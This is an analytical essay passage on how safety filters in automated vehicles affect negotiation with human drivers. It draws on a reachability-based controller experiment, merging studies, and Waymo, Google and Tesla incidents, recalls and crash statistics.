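*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) describes a full-size car that combined a hard safety constraint with an interactive planner. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as when one car joins a motorway while another leaves it. About three times a second, the planner chose a path using a model of how the human driver would probably respond. A controller followed this path, checking 100 times a second that the car could still avoid a collision whatever the other driver did. The researchers wanted the planner to remain free to nudge the car towards the other one as a signal.

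The controller relied on a value $V$ like the one in the Isaacs equation, which is positive when the car can still avoid a collision with a worst-case opponent. Calculating $V$ for about ten million combinations of position, heading and speed took 70 hours, but the car could then look up the answer almost instantly. As long as $V$ stayed above a small threshold, 0.05, the controller simply followed the plan. At or below the threshold, it limited itself to the actions in this set:

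$$\mathcal{U}_R(x) = \left\{\, u_R : \min_{u_H} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, u_R, u_H) \ge 0 \,\right\}$$

Here $x$ describes the two cars' relative position and their motion, and $f$ is the rate at which $x$ changes when the automated car takes action $u_R$ and the human driver takes action $u_H$. The product $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes, so the set contains the automated car's actions that keep $V$ from falling even if the human driver takes the worst possible action. The controller chose the action in this set closest to the plan.

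Only the automated car was full-size. To avoid injuries, the human driver controlled either a virtual car with a joystick or a model car one-tenth the normal size. The cars averaged about 8 m/s in the virtual-car tests and 4 m/s in the model-car tests, well below motorway speed.

The human driver sometimes swerved blindly into the automated car's path. The automated car swerved or braked only as much as it needed to, and still completed the lane swap. A more conventional controller, which abandoned the plan near danger and took the best available avoiding action, swerved far outside its lane. A third controller, which only followed the plan, didn't react to the intrusion.

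Leung and colleagues used the car's acceleration to measure how much each controller disturbed the drive. Their controller was almost as smooth as the one that only followed the plan and almost as safe as the one that abandoned it. This supports the idea that a filter can protect a car without ruining its planned manoeuvre. But acceleration is a poor measure of negotiation, because a gentle correction could cancel a nudge while keeping the ride smooth.

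The guarantee did not hold. In every case $V$ briefly fell below zero, which means that a sufficiently hostile driver could have caused a crash. In one run $V$ dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, equivalent to a worst-case overlap of 30 cm between the cars. The model overestimated the automated car's ability to avoid a crash because it assumed the car could change its steering angle instantly, when turning the wheels from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds. It also overstated the danger from the human-driven car by assuming that car could change direction more abruptly than a real car can.

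A larger threshold might have allowed time for the steering, but it would have had to exceed 0.5. Two cars driving normally side by side at 8 m/s already have a value of about 0.5, so the controller would have intervened from the start and pushed the car away from its neighbour. The safety margin would then have prevented the lane swap it was supposed to protect, even with a careful, cooperative driver. The problem came mainly from the approximation, though. A more accurate model of both cars could reduce the margin needed, but it would need eight or nine variables instead of seven, which may be too many to compute.

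The controller could also overreact to harmless driving. In simulation, the automated car swerved when a human-driven car stayed in its own lane but slightly off-centre. With no limit set at the roadside, the swerve took the automated car off the road. The team then added a wall in two ways, and both kept the car from hitting it. The car steered back smoothly when the controller allowed for the wall throughout its planned path, but braked almost to a standstill when a separate reachability constraint took effect only near the wall.

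### How two people settle a merge

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, studied how two human drivers merge. Nine pairs of volunteers sat at separate screens with a top-down view of two lanes joining into one, and controlled only their speed. Each pair merged 110 times, from 11 combinations of starting positions and speeds that would all have led to a collision if neither driver had reacted.

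Neither driver had right of way. Both were told to keep to the starting speed but prevent a collision, and the steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from that speed. After a crash, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds, slightly longer than a whole trial.

The starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. In five of the ten uneven combinations, the same driver went first every time in every pair, and a sixth had only one exception. The main influence was a driver's projected lead, which is how far ahead they would be at the merge point if both drivers kept their speed. In the fitted model, each extra metre of projected lead roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first.

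For the same projected lead, starting 0.8 m/s faster than the other driver cut a driver's odds of going first by a factor of about 15. The faster car was usually further back when the drivers took control, and people seem to have given more weight to who was visibly ahead. The experimenters set the starting speeds, so those speeds weren't evidence of what either driver intended.

Changes of speed did reveal intentions. The drivers watched both cars for a few seconds before they could use the pedals. In most of the merges that ended without a collision, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they had control, so neither clearly acted first. They had apparently already reached the same conclusion about who should go first. An automated car that holds back when it is clearly ahead could disrupt this agreement, because the other driver may already be slowing down for it.

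Drivers took longest to settle a merge when neither started with an advantage. These trials also had the most crashes, 5 in 90, compared with 28 in all 990 trials. The overall crash rate of nearly 3% would be disastrous on a road, but a crash in the simulator meant only a short wait.

After their first response, drivers tended to hold the pedal steady until something prompted a new decision. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people settle for a plan that is good enough instead of constantly looking for the best one. If so, drivers may not react to every small correction from a filter that adjusts an automated car's motion many times a second. A clear change of speed might be a better signal, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no automated car.

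The results also raise a problem for filters that infer a driver's character from their movements, like the one Tian and colleagues tested on roundabout recordings. Siebinga and colleagues warn against labelling drivers as rude or courteous without taking starting positions into account. A driver may slow down because they are behind, and a filter that wrongly classifies this as courtesy could predict that the same driver will make room later, even from a position in which most people would go first.

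The volunteers were young, with an average age of 25, and each met the same partner throughout, so the pairs may have developed their own habits. The view from above made speeds easier to judge than they are from a driver's seat. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) uses a more realistic setup for lane changes, with two linked simulators that recreate situations from recorded motorway traffic. The drivers judge the interaction from both sides, which could show whether a signal one driver meant as a request felt like a threat to the other.

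### When people know the machine will give way

Cooper's online volunteers bullied a self-driving car once they found that it backed down, and a few of Soni and Fox's pedestrians deliberately tested the passenger who could stop their vehicle. In the cafeteria experiment, one customer noticed that the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path whenever someone blocked it, and the customer kept moving to stay in front of it. In the lane-swapping experiment, a person steered the model car into the full-size car's path, and the full-size car swerved gently out of the way.

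The lane-swapping example shows that a driver can push such a car aside even with a vehicle a tenth of its size. It doesn't show that drivers would choose to, because the test called for dangerous driving. The cafeteria customer blocked the robot without being asked, but one playful person's behavior can't show how common this is. Unlike a driver, the customer also wasn't trying to get somewhere faster and had almost nothing to fear from a slow robot.

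Small samples are a particular problem here because a few bullies could be enough to hold up a cautious car. If 5% of people would exploit such a car, a study of 27 volunteers would have a one in four chance of including none of them, while a car that met 200 pedestrians a day would meet about ten of them daily.

Volunteers may be pushier than they would be on a road because the stakes are low, but they may also be better behaved because a researcher is watching or because they have agreed to follow instructions. In Siebinga and colleagues' merges, the volunteers had no reason to hurry and were told explicitly that it was not a race, so their readiness to let each other go is weak evidence of how a commuter who is late for work would behave.

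To isolate the effect of knowing that a vehicle will yield, researchers could show two groups the same vehicle movements and tell only one group that the vehicle always stops. If that group pushed in more often from the first encounter, the knowledge itself would be the cause. If both groups started out polite and grew bolder over many encounters, they would be learning from experience. The difference matters for a driverless fleet because hiding which cars are automated might prevent the first effect but would do less about the second if people could recognize the cars by how they drive.

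## Driverless cars in service

In 2009 one of Google's test cars got stuck at a four-way stop, where every driver has to stop and the first to arrive goes first. The car was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward in the hope of going first (Matt Richtel and Conor Dougherty, New York Times, September 2015).

Few people had encountered a driverless car in 2009, so the other drivers were probably treating it like any other car. A rule that required only that the others still be able to stop would often have allowed the car to go, because a driver who creeps at 1 m/s, takes a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in a little over a metre. By 2011, according to Erico Guizzo in IEEE Spectrum, Google had programmed its cars to edge forward when others didn't take turns, to signal an intention to go.

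### A bus that didn't yield and a stop that wasn't one

A Google car made the opposite error on 14 February 2016 in Mountain View, California. It had moved to the right of a wide lane to turn right, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It let some traffic pass, then pulled back towards the centre of the lane at less than 2 mph and hit the side of a bus travelling at about 15 mph. Google explained in its monthly report that the car had predicted the bus would slow down or let it in. The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and expected the same. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

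Counting on the bus to slow down was not reckless in itself. According to Google's accident report, the vehicles made contact about three seconds after the test driver saw the bus. At 15 mph, the bus would have been roughly 20 m away when he saw it. A bus driver who took a second to respond and braked at 4 m/s² could have stopped in about 12 m. The car's mistake was to keep moving when the bus didn't slow down, although at under 2 mph it could have stopped within about half a metre. RSS requires a car to stop moving sideways when the space beside it becomes too small, which would have covered this case.

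In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which could break traffic law by rolling through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla told the regulator NHTSA that the car did this only when it detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, could see well enough, and was on a road with a limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes but agreed to disable the function.

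At that speed, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in under 2 m, so the rolling stop might well have satisfied a distance-based envelope, though it was still illegal. It also had little to do with negotiation, because the car was supposed to roll through only when there was nobody to negotiate with.

### What street videos can show

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked for such errors more systematically in *The Halting Problem* (2023). They analysed how road users yield to each other in publicly posted videos of Teslas running Full Self-Driving and of cars from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Sometimes the cars failed to yield to others, and sometimes they failed to go when others yielded to them.

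If a driverless car doesn't respond when another driver offers to let it go first, the negotiation can break down. The driver who stopped to let it through will eventually give up and set off, perhaps just as the driverless car does. Video captures this timing well, but crash statistics omit it.

Videos posted by the public can show that a driverless car has a fault, but they are much less useful for finding the cause. If a driver stops to let a driverless car through and the car stays where it is, a strict safety filter may have forbidden it to go, or its software may not have recognised the offer. The car would look the same from the pavement in both cases. The videos also can't show how common a fault is, because people tend to post odd moments.

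### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

For years Waymo's cars had a reputation for extreme politeness. Passengers and other drivers complained that the cars hesitated too long when merging and sat for minutes behind badly parked vehicles, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro*. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Katherine Bindley, who covered the cars for the Wall Street Journal, says that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the human go first.

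In late 2025 Waymo confirmed that it had deliberately made its cars "confidently assertive". Its product director, Chris Ludwick, explained that a car that drives too passively can disrupt traffic. Waymo had run into the problem that rules against obstructing traffic are meant to prevent. Ludwick said the cars were still programmed to obey traffic rules.

Bindley found that Waymos in San Francisco had become more likely to take their turn when they reached a stop first. Witnesses also said some cars had started changing lanes without signalling, accelerating too hard at pedestrian crossings or rolling through stop signs. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled one over for an illegal U-turn and spoke to an operator through the car's speaker.

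Only some of these manoeuvres are assertive in the sense of claiming space while leaving others able to respond. Taking one's turn at a four-way stop is, but changing lanes without signalling makes it harder for others to respond, and an illegal U-turn may involve nobody else. The accounts also don't establish that all of these manoeuvres came from the same change in programming. Nobody reported whether human drivers had been taking advantage of the politer cars, or whether they stopped doing so when the cars changed. That information would have directly tested the bargaining argument.

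### A courteous reason for passing a school bus

One of Waymo's recalls from the same period shows how misleading outward behaviour can be. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the bus was still signalling, which would have looked like impatience to a bystander.

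Waymo gave a different explanation in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

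The features existed before the release and had not caused this behaviour. The new predictions triggered them in the wrong place, so changing one part of the software altered how a rule in another part worked. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In November 2025 it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a signalling school bus took priority over avoiding obstruction.

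In the filing, Waymo did not link this release to its assertive style, although the two overlapped in time. Waymo's explanation may also be incomplete. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### The crash record

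Waymo's overall crash record is good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places. Companies report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers would not, so IIHS counted only crashes that a person would probably report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile. Waymo (2026) published its own comparison, which covers a longer period and counts crashes by injury severity.

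| Analysis | Period | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 2021 to 2024 | about 50 million | 64 likely to be reported to police | 68% fewer |
| Waymo, any injury | to March 2026 | over 220 million | about 155 | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | to March 2026 | over 220 million | about 3 | 94% fewer |

The crash counts in the two Waymo rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided. For example, Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 707 more injury crashes over the same miles. If that is 82% of the human total, the total is about 862, which leaves 155 for Waymo.

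Neither analysis separates the earlier, polite driving style from the later, assertive one. The IIHS data end a year before the change became public. Waymo's figures are running totals that combine a few months of the new style with years of the old one.

When Bindley discussed the change, Waymo was reporting 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The figure was 94% by June 2026 and 95% in September (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the comparison is otherwise unchanged, a cumulative figure like this can only improve when the newer miles are better than the older average. This is mildly reassuring, but human drivers would have had only about 50 such crashes by March 2026, so a single extra crash would have moved Waymo's figure by two percentage points.

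A fleet's overall crash reduction also depends on where it drives. The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. If human drivers crashed at the same rate in both cities, a fleet with three-quarters of its miles in Phoenix would have 66% fewer crashes than they did. If three-quarters of its miles were in San Francisco instead, the figure would fall to 45% without any change in how the cars drove. Waymo's operations changed a good deal over the period, as it added Atlanta, airports and a larger area around San Francisco.

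Some of the advantage is unrelated to negotiation. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving no other vehicle and 68% fewer crashes overall, so the reduction in crashes with other vehicles must have been smaller than 68%. A computer never drives drunk or falls asleep, so it would do well at avoiding crashes that involve no other vehicle, with or without a formal envelope.

Crash totals also leave out most of the problems hesitation causes. A car that waits three minutes behind a parked van adds nothing to its own crash count. If a frustrated driver behind it overtakes and hits somebody else, that crash may never appear in the waiting car's record.

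### Freeways in 2026

Waymo had more trouble on freeways, which many people in the industry had expected to be easier than cities. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between the cones of closed lanes near San Francisco. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

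In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May incidents might have happened because the car did not recognise the construction zone or because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The company recalled 3,871 cars and took them off freeways. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards and slow down whenever the car might be in one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and in late July *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just starting.

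The second reason is that a car avoiding one hazard may drive into another, as the lane-swapping car did when it swerved off the road in simulation. If an envelope covers only the distances to other vehicles, a coned-off lane may count as the safest place on the road because it is empty. Requiring larger distances would favor that lane even more, so more caution might not have prevented the incidents.

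The problem continued after the update. According to Rivers, Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

Around the same time, a Waymo met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area. Police were driving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while others cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video filmed by a passenger in another vehicle. The Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers then moved their cars to block it, and it settled back into the line. Rivers adds that it briefly used the shoulder. Potter dates the incident to 6 November, while Rivers puts it a day after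 the one in Burlingame.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring its cars from the state's freeways. The department told KQED that repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that the traffic-break incident had also contributed (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused its freeway service across the country (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

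On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November. At the end of the month its cars were still off the freeways, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

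### Whether the cars had become too assertive

The details of these events don't fit well with the simple explanation that problems arose because Waymo made its overly cautious cars drive more assertively.

At the traffic break, the car's movements resembled a good merge. It advanced a little towards a gap, waited for a reaction, and gave up when the other side refused. Other drivers might have welcomed this at the end of a slip road. Its error was to treat the gap as negotiable when the police had closed the road. Hogan similarly argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars are good at not hitting things but that driving also depends on understanding people. A tighter envelope might have stopped the car if the gap was short, but the car still wouldn't have recognised what the patrol cars meant, and it would have made the same mistake with a larger gap.

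The manual-direction recall also seems to involve understanding more than boldness. A person told to wait by an officer keeps waiting when a lorry briefly hides the officer. To do the same, a car has to retain the instruction after its sensors can no longer detect the officer. Waymo's account is too brief to show whether this is exactly what went wrong.

Assertiveness could still have contributed. A car that puts more weight on making progress will look harder for a way around stopped traffic, so each failure to recognise why the traffic has stopped will have worse consequences. The old, deferential cars might have waited behind the police even without recognising what they were doing. Engineers could test this by replaying the recorded approach with the software from before the change and checking whether it also moves towards the gap.

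Hesitation is just as hard to trace to an envelope. A Waymo that stands still at an open junction might be doing so for several reasons:

- Its sensors or perception software report an obstacle that isn't there.
- Its prediction software expects another driver to go.
- Its planner would rather wait than make someone else brake.
- Its safety filter has rejected the planner's proposal to go.
- It has asked a remote worker for help and is waiting for an answer.

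The only clear case of an envelope preventing negotiation is a filter rejecting an action because of a formal guarantee. A planner may also learn to avoid proposals that its filter would reject, so the envelope makes the car hesitate even though the filter never intervenes. Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes. The cars might have been deadlocked, each obeying the same limits, or the street might have been blocked.

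Waymo has said little about which of these parts contains hard limits. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo blog post from December 2025, describes learned models that generate the car's trajectories and onboard software that validates them, which resembles a planner with a safety filter. But the post omits the distances, braking rates and worst-case assumptions behind the validation, and how often validation changes a plan. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo made its cars more assertive by loosening a limit, improving its predictions or weighting progress more heavily in the planner within the same limits. The last two would support the claim that a car can drive assertively without giving up its guarantee.

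### Data that could isolate an envelope's effect

The most useful record would be a log of every time the filter changed the planner's decision. Each entry would include what the planner proposed, what the car did, which assumption caused the change and how the other road user behaved afterwards. Engineers could then count how many failed merges followed an intervention, and how often the behaviour the filter guarded against, such as the driver behind accelerating, occurred. They would also need some runs with a second planner, trained without the filter, to find any hesitation the first had learned from it.

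A log still can't show how the other driver would have reacted to a car that drove more assertively. To find out, a company could run two versions of its software at the same time, identical except for one setting in the envelope, and randomly assign them to cars in the same city. The company would already have to consider both settings safe. Random assignment would account for the changes in place, season and traffic that make comparisons over time difficult.

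Such a trial could measure hesitation quickly. Suppose cars with the stricter setting give up on 10% of contested lane changes and cars with the looser setting give up on 8%. About 3,200 contested lane changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each car met one contested lane change a day, a fleet of Waymo's size could collect all of them in less than two days.

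Measuring the effect on safety would take far longer. Waymo's cars had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026. Each group would need about 610 million miles for the trial to have the same chance of detecting a 20% increase in that rate. The trial would last nearly six years at the 4 million miles a week that the whole fleet was driving in June. Researchers would therefore have to rely on more frequent events, such as hard braking by the driver behind, and show separately that these events predict crashes.

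Companies could also use their existing recordings to test whether people exploit cautious cars. They could compare how often human drivers took a Waymo's turn at four-way stops before and after it became more assertive, and check whether this had been increasing in neighbourhoods where people met the cars every day. Hiding the cars' sensors and markings would help separate people's reactions to the brand from reactions to the driving.

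Little of this information reaches the public. The IIHS notes that American companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate even a basic crash rate for them.
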